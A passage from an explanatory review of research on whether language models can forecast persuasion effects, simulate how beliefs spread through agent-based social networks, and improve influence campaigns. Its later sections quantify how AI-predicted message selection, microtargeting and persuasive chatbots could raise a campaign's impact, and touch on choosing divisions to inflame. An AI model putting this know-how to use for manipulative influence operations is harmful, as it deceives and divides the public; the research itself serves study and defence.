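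Simulations of groups have also succeeded. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments. These tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss, see an adverse military event as deliberate, and reject a proposal because an adversary wrote it. The simulated participants decided alone, discussed as equals, or advised a leader. The simulated effects matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals and had the right direction in five of six comparisons between groups, but the effect sizes were less reliable. The human results had been public since 2022, so they could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

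### Vaccination in Ghana and Sweden

The direction of a campaign's effect is often easy to guess, since most campaigns move people at least slightly the intended way. A health ministry that has to pay for a campaign needs to know how much it will change what people do. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested whether AI could predict this for two field experiments about COVID vaccination, in which official records showed who got the vaccine. The Ghanaian trial offered people in rural villages a health message or one of two cash payments. The Swedish trial compared a payment of 200 kronor with four other treatments.

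The researchers used GPT-4o and four open-weight models. They tested the open-weight models as released, after fine-tuning on related trials and surveys, after fine-tuning on a 20% pilot sample of the trial itself, and after both. They compared the predictions with results from participants whose data was not used to train the models.

Without the pilot, the models predicted poorly. In Sweden, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the unseen participants, while the four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Some of the released models were off by as much as 75 points when predicting a group's vaccination rate. One that seemed accurate about the Swedish effects had predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated whatever they were offered, which amounts to predicting no effect.

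GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points for the payment, which matches the published result for the full trial. That result came out before GPT-4o was trained, so it may have been in the training data.

The pilot data made the synthetic participants look much more realistic, and their vaccination rates came close to the real ones. But the effects they showed were largely copied from the pilot, including results that were due to chance. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 among everyone else. Models trained on the pilot alone predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points. In Ghana, the models linked the pilot's results to the names of particular villages and applied little of what they had learned to other villages.

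Batistoni and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reproduce outcomes without learning how the interventions change them. Their data also allow a milder reading, because the trials were too small to distinguish a model that had learned the effects from one that had not. Only two of the eight effects, the Swedish payment and the smaller Ghanaian one, were statistically distinguishable from zero. Using the pilot's results or predicting no effect at all was about as accurate as using the tuned models, and the errors of all these forecasts were within the range that chance could produce. The trials show convincingly that models without a pilot failed, but they provide weaker evidence about the tuned models.

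The health message in Ghana had no clear effect either, so there may have been little for any forecaster to predict.

Synthetic participants can also add to a human sample. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) treats simulated answers as unreliable substitutes for real ones and works out when they can make an experiment more precise. The usual method starts with the model's predictions for a large group, measures how wrong they are for a smaller group of real participants, and subtracts that error. With this correction, a bad model wastes money but does not bias the result.

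Batistoni and colleagues tried a version of this method. In Sweden, the best model improved precision as much as adding 15% more participants, or about 250 people, would have. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did almost as well. In Ghana, where the questionnaire had no such questions, the model's predictions about individuals were almost useless.

### Newer models and direct forecasts

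The strongest evidence for improvement comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and had them predict the effects directly, without simulated participants or internet access. She scored each model only on papers that first became public after its training data ended, and excluded studies whose results had leaked earlier.

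The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than 3 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Because most effects are small, the comparison with simpler forecasts is more informative than the median error alone.

| Forecast for papers released since May 2026 | Mean squared error |
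|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the lazy forecast's, without the shrinking that GPT-4's predictions needed. When its forecast was one point higher, the real effect was on average 0.86 points higher, so it exaggerated only slightly. The newer models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for all but GPT-5.1 it did so about that often. Their ranges were wider for effects they predicted less accurately, so a campaign or ministry could use the width to decide which messages need a real experiment.

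Vivalt's sample covers many kinds of economic interventions, from pricing to training, so it isn't a test of persuasion in particular. She also selected studies with detailed plans, which rumours don't have, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the study used effects that the models could not have read about and tested forecasts of their size as well as their order.

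It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from asking directly. GPT-6 Astra's error was more than a quarter lower than GPT-5.1's on the same questions, so the model matters. But REFLEX also favoured direct judgments, and in the study by Gong and colleagues, asking for percentages described a group's opinions better than simulating its members did. A forecaster who only wants to predict a message's effect may not need a synthetic population.

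Newer models do not necessarily exaggerate effects when they simulate people, either. Shao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeat two experiments in which people learned how many others cared about climate change. In one, Americans learned that 79% of their compatriots thought people should try to fight global warming. The model did not noticeably overestimate the effects on people's intentions, but it badly underestimated how much they would revise their beliefs about others. Those beliefs shifted by 0.351 standard deviations among the humans and by 0.065 among the simulated participants. Halving the predictions would have made GPT-4's predictions more accurate, but it would have made this error worse.

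Training a model on experiments can also improve its predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The researchers fine-tuned several models on individual answers. In studies left out of the training, the predictions of their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers.

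That is a large gain, but in the quantity that Li and Ji warn about. Kolluri and colleagues measured how well the model reproduced people's answers in each condition, and a model can improve at that without better predicting the difference between conditions. According to Batistoni and colleagues, the evidence that models trained on large collections of experiments work comes mostly from new participants or new conditions in familiar kinds of study. Their own fine-tuning on related trials didn't carry over to Ghana or Sweden, though they used far less data and a narrower set of studies. Scoring Socrates-Qwen-14B on treatment effects from new experiments would be a simple way to settle the matter.

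### Scandals, lasting effects and other countries

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose a message or a payment, described it precisely and decided at random who would receive it. In a scandal, by contrast, the facts come out over days, opponents dispute them, and people hear about them from sources they already like or dislike. A forecaster would have to predict which version reaches whom before predicting its effect. Checking the forecast is also difficult, because when a whole country hears the news at once, there is no control group.

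Economic shocks affect people in ways that a description cannot, because people who read about a bank failure in a survey don't lose their savings. Li and Ji found that the models predicted the effects of interventions based on social norms more accurately than those of interventions that asked people to imagine a situation for themselves. They suggest that a model trained on text has little access to personal experience. If so, the effects of events people live through should be harder to predict than those of arguments they read.

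The vaccine test shows that GPT-4 can judge the immediate effect of a short false or misleading message on its readers, but it does not show whether GPT-4 could predict which rumours people would believe after friends had repeated them and officials had denied them.

Survey experiments also usually measure opinions within minutes of showing people a message. A message that moves people by 5 points today could have no effect by next month, so a forecaster who ranked messages by their immediate effect might choose one that fades over one that lasts. Some of the forecasts Vivalt scored were about later outcomes, but her main results combine them with the rest.

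The most encouraging results on persuasion come from American samples. Outside the United States, Li and Ji's models did not do consistently better in richer countries, even though most of the training text comes from them. A pilot survey to check how realistic the models' answers were would not have shown where to trust their predicted treatment effects, either. For OpenAI's model, only Chile, China and Portugal ranked in the top ten countries for both realistic answers and accurate treatment effects.

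## Can simulated societies show how beliefs spread?

Survey experiments leave out what happens once people talk to each other. Researchers try to study this with simulated societies, in which copies of a language model play different people and react to one another's posts. A researcher can run the same society twice, once with a message and once without it, which nobody can do with a real country.

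### Rules and language models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In an agent-based model, many simplified people, called agents, react to one another over repeated steps, and their reactions produce a pattern across the whole group. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method's use in social science to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. The modeller writes the rules for the agents' behaviour by hand, such as Granovetter's rule that people join a riot once enough others have.

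Anyone can inspect such rules, but social scientists objected that they reduced people to a few if-then statements, and that modellers often chose them because they seemed sensible, not because data supported them. With enough adjustable settings, modellers can also fit almost any result.

In the newer simulations, a language model replaces most of the hand-written rules. Each agent has a persona and a list of accounts it follows, and together these lists form the network. In each round, the software activates some agents and gives each one a feed of posts from accounts it follows and popular posts by strangers. It adds a summary of the agent's earlier actions, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model then chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as liking a post, replying, following someone or doing nothing. The result can appear in other agents' feeds in the next round.

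The software also needs a rule for changing agents' beliefs. It can prompt the model for the agent's new belief, or calculate the change with a formula the researchers wrote. This choice largely determines how many other agents each newly persuaded agent persuades.

### A million agents

An early simulation of this kind, Generative Agents (2023), had 25 agents in a small virtual town. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), a later platform called AgentSociety has simulated more than 10,000 agents. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million. Their simulator imitates X and Reddit, including how each site selects posts, and lets agents choose from 21 actions.

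These totals can be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that not all agents in OASIS are active all the time, and that some of their actions don't use the language model. In the run with a million ordinary agents, each had a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps. At that rate, about 55% (0.99 to the power of 60) would never have been active.

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cascades from Twitter. They gave each simulation the 100 to 700 users in the original cascade, with their profiles, earlier posts, follow links and usual hours of activity. They then compared how many users joined over time, how wide the cascade became and how many steps it travelled from the first post. The error, normalized for size, was about 30%. The simulated cascades had about the right number of participants, but the chains of users passing a post along ended too early.

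That is a respectable result for a model as small as Meta's Llama 3 8B. But a forecaster with a new message would find it harder, because nobody could know in advance which few hundred of a platform's users to simulate.

### Facebook's voting experiment

One of the largest experiments on social influence, published by Bond and colleagues in 2012, involved 61 million Facebook users. On election day, some users saw a reminder to vote with information about polling places. Others also saw pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button, and a control group saw neither message. Voting records showed that the version with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the plain reminder had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the messages produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 by influencing the recipients' friends and friends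 of friends.

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, repeated this experiment with about 20,000 agents in a simulator called LLM-SocioPol. They took the agents' backgrounds from US census data and their network from Twitter. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the agents, with the more capable versions playing people with more education and more demanding jobs. Another language model gave each agent a political label that included how likely it was to vote.

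In each session, an agent saw up to five posts and rated from 0 to 4 how likely it was to vote. Treated agents also saw a banner that began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!" In the social version, the banner also gave the number of users who planned to vote and named up to six whom the agent followed. On election day, each agent decided whether to vote.

| | Facebook | LLM-SocioPol |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 million people | About 20,000 agents |
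| Time exposed to the message | Election day | Up to 30 days |
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Votes gained through the network for each vote gained directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |

In the simulation, as on Facebook, the social message raised turnout more than the plain one. Turnout rose by 5.6 points when every agent received the social message, compared with 1.2 for the plain one. In three of five runs, the experimental comparison showed no significant effect of the plain message, which also matches the Facebook result. However, most people would probably have guessed that the social message would work better, and the Facebook experiment is famous enough that GPT-4.1 may have learned its result in training.

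In the simulation, the direct effect was ten times too large, and the ratio of the network's contribution to the direct effect was less than a tenth of the real figure. Both errors matter for predicting spread. The ratio is low partly because the direct effect is inflated, so it doesn't show that the agents ignored each other.

Shirani and Bayati suggest that the effect was large because the agents saw the message for a month, in a world without jobs, children or competing news. They think the network contributed too little because the agents never met in person. The long exposure probably explains part of the exaggeration, but even in the early rounds the social message raised intentions to vote by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, almost four times Facebook's effect on actual votes. Shirani and Bayati also note that contacting voters raised turnout by 1% to 10% in other experiments,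 but matching those results is weak support for the simulator because it was meant to reproduce the Facebook experiment.

The simulated effects on intentions and votes were similar, which Shirani and Bayati take as evidence that an agent's intentions reliably predict its vote. But the election-day prompt reminded each agent of its latest stated intention, which encouraged it to vote that way.

### Agents that agree too easily

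A turnout figure combines thousands of reactions, so it cannot show where a simulation went wrong. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compared people and agents one step at a time. They used an earlier experiment in which participants rated, from 0 to 4, how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. Participants then saw other people's ratings, could change their own, and chose whom to follow.

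Proma and colleagues used demographic details and a short personality test to build a digital twin of each of 341 participants. Each twin went through the same steps as its human counterpart and saw what that person had seen. Three rounds per person gave 1,023 comparisons for each of 12 open models.

The twins' initial beliefs did not match people's well. Even for the best model, the correlation between people's first ratings and their twins' was only 0.31. Models designed to reason before answering were especially likely to disagree with the statements, perhaps because two-thirds of the statements were false and these models were better at recognising the false ones. A simulation of how a false rumour spreads would be inaccurate from the start if its agents already knew the rumour was false and the public did not.

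The researchers measured conformity by correlating each participant's change in rating with the gap between their first rating and the average rating of the people they saw. If someone at 1 sees others averaging 3, the gap is 2, and a conformist will move up. The correlation was about 0.32 for humans. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, and significantly higher for eight of them. Some correlation would appear even without any influence, because people who happen to start unusually low tend to answer higher the second time. But this effect applies to humans too, and the models also changed their ratings more than humans did.

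Small differences in conformity add up over repeated rounds. Suppose a person closes 10% of the remaining gap between their opinion and their friends' in each round, while an agent closes 30%, and the friends' opinion doesn't change. After five rounds, 59% of the original disagreement remains for the person but only 17% for the agent.

The agents' choice of whom to follow could make this worse. Their choices were similar to the humans' overall, but in seven of the nine models that completed this step, the agents followed people whose views were further from their own than humans did. Over many rounds, agents that listen to more distant views and give in more easily would probably agree too soon. A real society's divisions could disappear from the simulation even if the agents' opinions matched that society's at the start.

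OASIS showed a similar weakness when simulating Reddit. Yang and colleagues gave some comments an artificial first like or dislike, as an earlier experiment had done with people. Humans and agents responded similarly to a like. After a dislike, the agents tended to dislike the comment too, while people were more likely to correct it with likes.

Proma and colleagues tested only open models with personas that had little detail, so their results are weaker evidence about leading commercial models or twins built from long interviews. Among the models they tested, larger ones were not consistently better.

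### When researchers write the belief rule

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem differently. Its simulator, built on OASIS, models influence campaigns run by AI agents. Language models write the posts and choose the actions, but a formula determines whether an ordinary agent, called a civilian, changes its belief.

Each main comparison used 10,000 civilians and 13 pairs of runs. One run in each pair included 1,000 campaign accounts, and the other had the same civilians, platform and rules but no campaign. A larger trial with 100,000 civilians showed only that the software could run at that scale. The researchers measured the difference within each pair as directional lift:

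directional lift = change in average belief with the campaign − change without it

If trust rises by 0.5 points with a campaign meant to raise it and by 0.3 points without the campaign, the lift is 0.2 points. When a campaign is meant to lower a belief, the sign is reversed, so a positive lift always means the campaign moved the belief in the intended direction.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was about 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects, and 0.34 for a campaign to reduce trust in public institutions. All three were statistically significant, but Olejnik and colleagues state plainly that they do not estimate real persuasion. The formula shows why:

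change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model judge scores each post's persuasiveness and direction, and gives its own confidence. Nobody has checked those scores against human reactions. The researchers set the update rate, which controls how far beliefs move. If persuasiveness and trust are both 0.5, confidence is 0.8, the update rate is 0.5, and the remaining factors are 1, the post moves the civilian's belief by 0.1 points. Doubling the update rate doubles the movement to 0.2, even though the post and the civilian are the same.

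Statistical significance doesn't help with this, because it shows only that the lift was larger than the random variation between runs of the simulator. The figures also don't show that trust in institutions is easier to shift than support for eating insects, because the two designs differed in other ways.

The formula has an advantage over asking a language model for the new belief because anyone can see the assumption and change it. Olejnik and colleagues intend the simulator for defensive exercises and testing assumptions about campaigns. For those purposes, a complete record of which civilian saw which post can be useful even if the size of the effect is arbitrary.

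### Agents persuading agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which LLM agents tried to persuade other agents, using four models from OpenAI and Google. Each simulation used one of five networks, with 18 to 42 agents, and one of 55 statements about policy. One agent argued for the statement, and in half of the runs a second agent argued against it. After each of ten rounds, the researchers estimated the other agents' beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

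With one persuader, the simulated people's beliefs generally moved in that persuader's direction. With two persuaders, their beliefs ended close to the answer the language model gave without a persona, feed or network. A simulated debate may therefore drift towards the model's default answer, regardless of what the public thinks.

The shape of the network mattered too. In the densest network, 22% to 52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. With two persuaders, the pattern reversed, and the one arguing for the statement drew more agents in the dense network than in the sparser ones. The study had only one dense network, so something else about that network could explain these differences.

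The agents said they had changed their minds in only 0.18% of their messages, so anyone who read the messages alone would have missed much of the shift in their opinions.

These findings are about language models, and the researchers did not compare them with data on human persuasion. To test whether they apply to people, someone would have to put volunteers through the same rounds, with the same statements and similar networks, and ask them privately after each round what they believed. The agents would need to start with real people's opinions. In this study, each agent's place in the network determined its starting views, so the effects of network position and starting views are hard to separate. The researchers would also have to randomly assign which posts each person saw, because the existing data on exposure show associations, not causes.

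### Ten personas on ten dates

A comparison with real behaviour can still be too small to show much. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under COVID-19 restrictions. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite a persona, the date and the strictness of the rules, and it estimated how likely that person was to do things such as go to work or use public transport. They averaged these estimates across personas, adjusted them to fit Google's movement records from the first year of the pandemic, and compared the resulting predictions with records from October 2021 onwards.

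The test used ten personas on ten dates. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points of change from normal levels.

| Category | Conventional statistical model | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
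| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.7% over the conventional model, but the simulation did better in three categories and worse in three. The average improvement comes entirely from the workplace category, where the conventional model did very badly. Without that category, the simulation's average error is about 18% higher than the conventional model's (29.4 versus 24.9).

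The personas also never interacted, so the test was closer to a very small silicon sample than to a simulated society. Even a much larger test of the same kind would not have shown whether the simulation could predict how one person influences another.

### The argument over validation

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable to the researchers, to paid online workers or to another language model. Most of the studies drew their conclusions from a single run. Other runs could end differently, as the Music Lab's parallel worlds did, so a single run can't show whether its result is typical or a fluke.

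They also argue that even the more rigorous studies often tested the wrong thing. A simulation of how a new feed algorithm would affect users needs agents that react to posts as people do, but researchers tended to check whether the agents' posts resembled human ones. This mistake is much like using realistic survey answers as evidence of accurately predicted treatment effects.

Larooij and Törnberg think an agent-based model can be useful either by matching a real system closely enough to make predictions or by being simple enough to explain how a mechanism works. Granovetter's model of a crowd helps explain riots because a reader can follow every step. Simulations with language models are not yet accurate enough to make predictions, and nobody can follow the billions of calculations inside their agents.

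Simulations are harder to make accurate when their agents lack variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that agents tend to behave like an "average persona", which limits the claims a simulation can support. This is especially a problem for predicting what triggers a riot or protest, because a crowd of average agents might never start one.

The defenders accept many of these faults but think researchers can fix them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines such simulations as a way to generate accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use like human-subject data. Jacy Anthis, interviewed for *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), lists the main problems as bias, too little variety, a tendency to please the user, alien ways of reasoning, and poor performance in new settings. He says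 better methods, such as building agents from interviews or training models specifically for simulation, already reduce some of these problems.

The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Larooij and Törnberg left out studies in which agents answered surveys alone, while much of the encouraging evidence in Miller's article comes from experiments of that kind, including GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects. Anthis also lists large-group behaviour as something simulations may struggle with, and says solving this problem may require a general theory of how language models work, which nobody has. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still described the methods for validating simulations that use language-model agents as "nascent".

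Researchers in Miller's article recommend combining simulated participants with a small human pilot, but this is much harder to do for a society. A pilot with 100 people provides 100 separate observations if they answer alone, but something closer to one if they influence one another in a single network. The Music Lab study had more than 14,000 participants but only eight social worlds to compare in each experiment.

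## How much would such a model add to an influence campaign?

A campaign can benefit from a model that predicts people's reactions even if the model can't simulate how beliefs spread. It could use the predictions to choose a better message, match different messages to different groups, or decide which division to inflame. The benefit depends partly on the model's accuracy and partly on how much the campaign would gain from a better choice. Even a perfectly accurate model would add nothing if all the campaign's messages worked equally well.

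### Choosing a better message

Suppose a campaign has n draft messages and uses the one that a model ranks highest. Its expected gain over using an average message is

expected gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n draws from a normal distribution will be, on average. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

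With 100 messages, the highest prediction tends to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average prediction. If r is 0.5, that message's true effect is on average half as many standard deviations above the average effect. So if s is one percentage point, the gain is 0.5 × 1 × 2.51, or about 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a perfect forecaster. Writing 1,000 messages instead of 100 would raise the gain only to 1.6 points, so mass-producing text with a language model adds less here than better predictions would. The formula assumes that predictions and effects follow bell curves.

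A correlation of 0.5 is close to the 0.47 that GPT-4 reached in survey megastudies. The best source for the spread of true effects is an archive of American campaigns' own experiments, which *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses in full. It holds 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. Participants watched either an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

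The last column of the table applies the formula to the archive, with 100 ads and a correlation of 0.5. All figures are in percentage points.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread of true effects | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2020, below the presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first spread from the 1.5 points given in the article's text to 1.4. The spread among ads within the same experiment was slightly smaller than these figures, but the chosen ad would still be roughly 50% to 75% more effective than an average one.

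A model might not reach 0.5 on real ads. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate each ad's tone, messenger, use of facts and other features that matter in theories of persuasion. Features that predicted success in one set of elections often didn't predict it in another. A language model that had learned what worked in past campaigns could have the same problem, although it would read the whole script instead of a list of ratings.

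How much a model adds also depends on how campaigns would choose messages without it. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on voters, who tend to be older and less political. Staff who choose by intuition may therefore do little better than average. But many campaigns no longer rely on intuition. Swayable claims in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

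Such tests are expensive when effects are small. With 830 participants per message and a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the chance error in each result is about 1.7 points (50/√830). If the true effects have a standard deviation of one point, the measured effects correlate with them at only about 0.5. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assume, testing 100 messages this way would cost about $200,000. Adjusting for participants' party and other characteristics would reduce the cost, but a model that reached the same correlation for a few dollars would still be much cheaper.

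Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a US Senate campaign would gain by testing its ads, assuming that untested advertising gains one vote for every $200. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 25,000 votes without testing, and testing would add another 15,197. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes without testing, and testing would add another 1,581. Testing helps rich campaigns most because they can afford larger experiments and can show the winning ad to more people. A cheap model could give smaller campaigns some of the benefit of larger experiments, but they still wouldn't have the money to show the winning ad to as many people.

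### Why effects shrink outside surveys

Survey participants agree to watch an ad and answer questions immediately afterwards, whereas viewers at home can ignore it, forget it or see the other side's reply before they vote. According to the *Errata*, an ad from the 2020 races below the presidential level moved support by about 1.5 points in a survey but only about 0.015 points in the field, roughly a hundredth as much. At that ratio, the table's 0.6-point gain would shrink to 0.006 points, or about 60 votes per million viewers.

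That ratio is rough, because it compares the survey results with an outside estimate of the effect of television advertising, not with field tests of the same ads. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion on television. If some ads lose more of their effect than others, the best ad in a survey may not be the best there.

### Matching messages to groups

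Matching messages to groups helps only if the groups react differently to the same message. In the campaign archive, average effects were similar for men and women and somewhat larger for independents than for partisans. This fits the earlier evidence that messages tend to move different groups by similar amounts.

The best evidence for matching ads to people comes from Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They showed more than 23,000 people ads about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a statistical model on the reactions. The model then chose ads for some of the more than 5,000 participants in a second phase. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than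 showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad moved people by 1 point, the matched ads would move them by 1.7.

Using up to four characteristics added no further benefit. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which tested a less common kind of campaign. So matching can work for a campaign that already knows how thousands of real people reacted to its ads. A campaign using a language model instead would have to rely on predicted reactions, and GPT-4 was poor at predicting how effects differ between groups.

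In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues, tailored to up to nine of a participant's characteristics. Averaged across the issues, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the best generic message by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved opinion by only 3.12 points, significantly less than the generic message.

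Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes or reduced it to a single typical opinion. Both errors appeared in the studies of synthetic respondents, so a campaign that used a model to write for particular groups could be addressing stereotypes. But perhaps the best arguments for these policies were good arguments for everyone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one.

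Research on personality is more favourable to matching. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small but consistent advantages for ads that match a person's personality, and estimates that better matching would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That estimate is based on how persuasive people rated the ads, which is weaker evidence than a change in their opinions. Disclosure does not seem to remove the advantage, which Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) still found when they showed people pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

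*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest comparison of matching with other methods. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had personal information about some participants, including their initial opinions and their reasons for them.

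| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model choose each reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

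Personalisation had a statistically clear effect, but no method added more than 1 point. For a campaign with access to several models, picking the right one would have mattered much more than knowing about the voter.

The results for chosen replies are also a test of message selection on real people. The second model had learned from earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade most. It helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. If so, s in the formula was smaller, and good predictions could add less.

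### How persuasive AI is now

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But the results varied a lot between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and more than half the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

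Newer models that converse with people have done better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video the researchers had tested in an earlier study.

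In the second experiment, which had no ads for comparison, the average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT-5 much less persuasive, which conflicts with the general benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A campaign could not safely assume that a method would work with one model because it had worked with another.

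These figures overstate AI's advantage over advertising. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Participants were also paid to take the survey. A campaign can show a video to someone who is waiting for a football match to resume, but it would have to persuade that person to start and continue a political conversation with a chatbot.

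Opinions about policies also seem to change more easily than opinions about famous candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a 2025 *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is still a large effect for a presidential election, but the study measured a change in attitude, and a shift of that size could occur with few of those voters changing their vote.

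Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims a model made, whether or not they were true, mattered most to how persuasive it was. The more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate, but false claims don't appear to be the source of this persuasive power, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

A campaign might want to test chatbots on simulated voters before real ones. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked people for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their minds, while the others shifted early and then moved partly back. Language models prompted to play the person being persuaded did not follow these patterns. They were also too easily swayed by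 a deliberately naive persuader, and changing the simulated audience changed which AI persuaders ranked best.

Moore and colleagues built a more realistic simulated person by giving it a network of related beliefs that each argument could strengthen or weaken. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary prompted model. But another language model assigned those scores, so they don't show that the improved version would choose the right message.

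### Choosing which division to inflame

Some influence campaigns try to set groups against each other instead of winning people over to a position. They seldom need AI to find a division, because journalists and pollsters have already described the largest ones. A model could be more useful if it found unnoticed divisions, or messages that would widen them, but the evidence so far suggests that models are poor at both.

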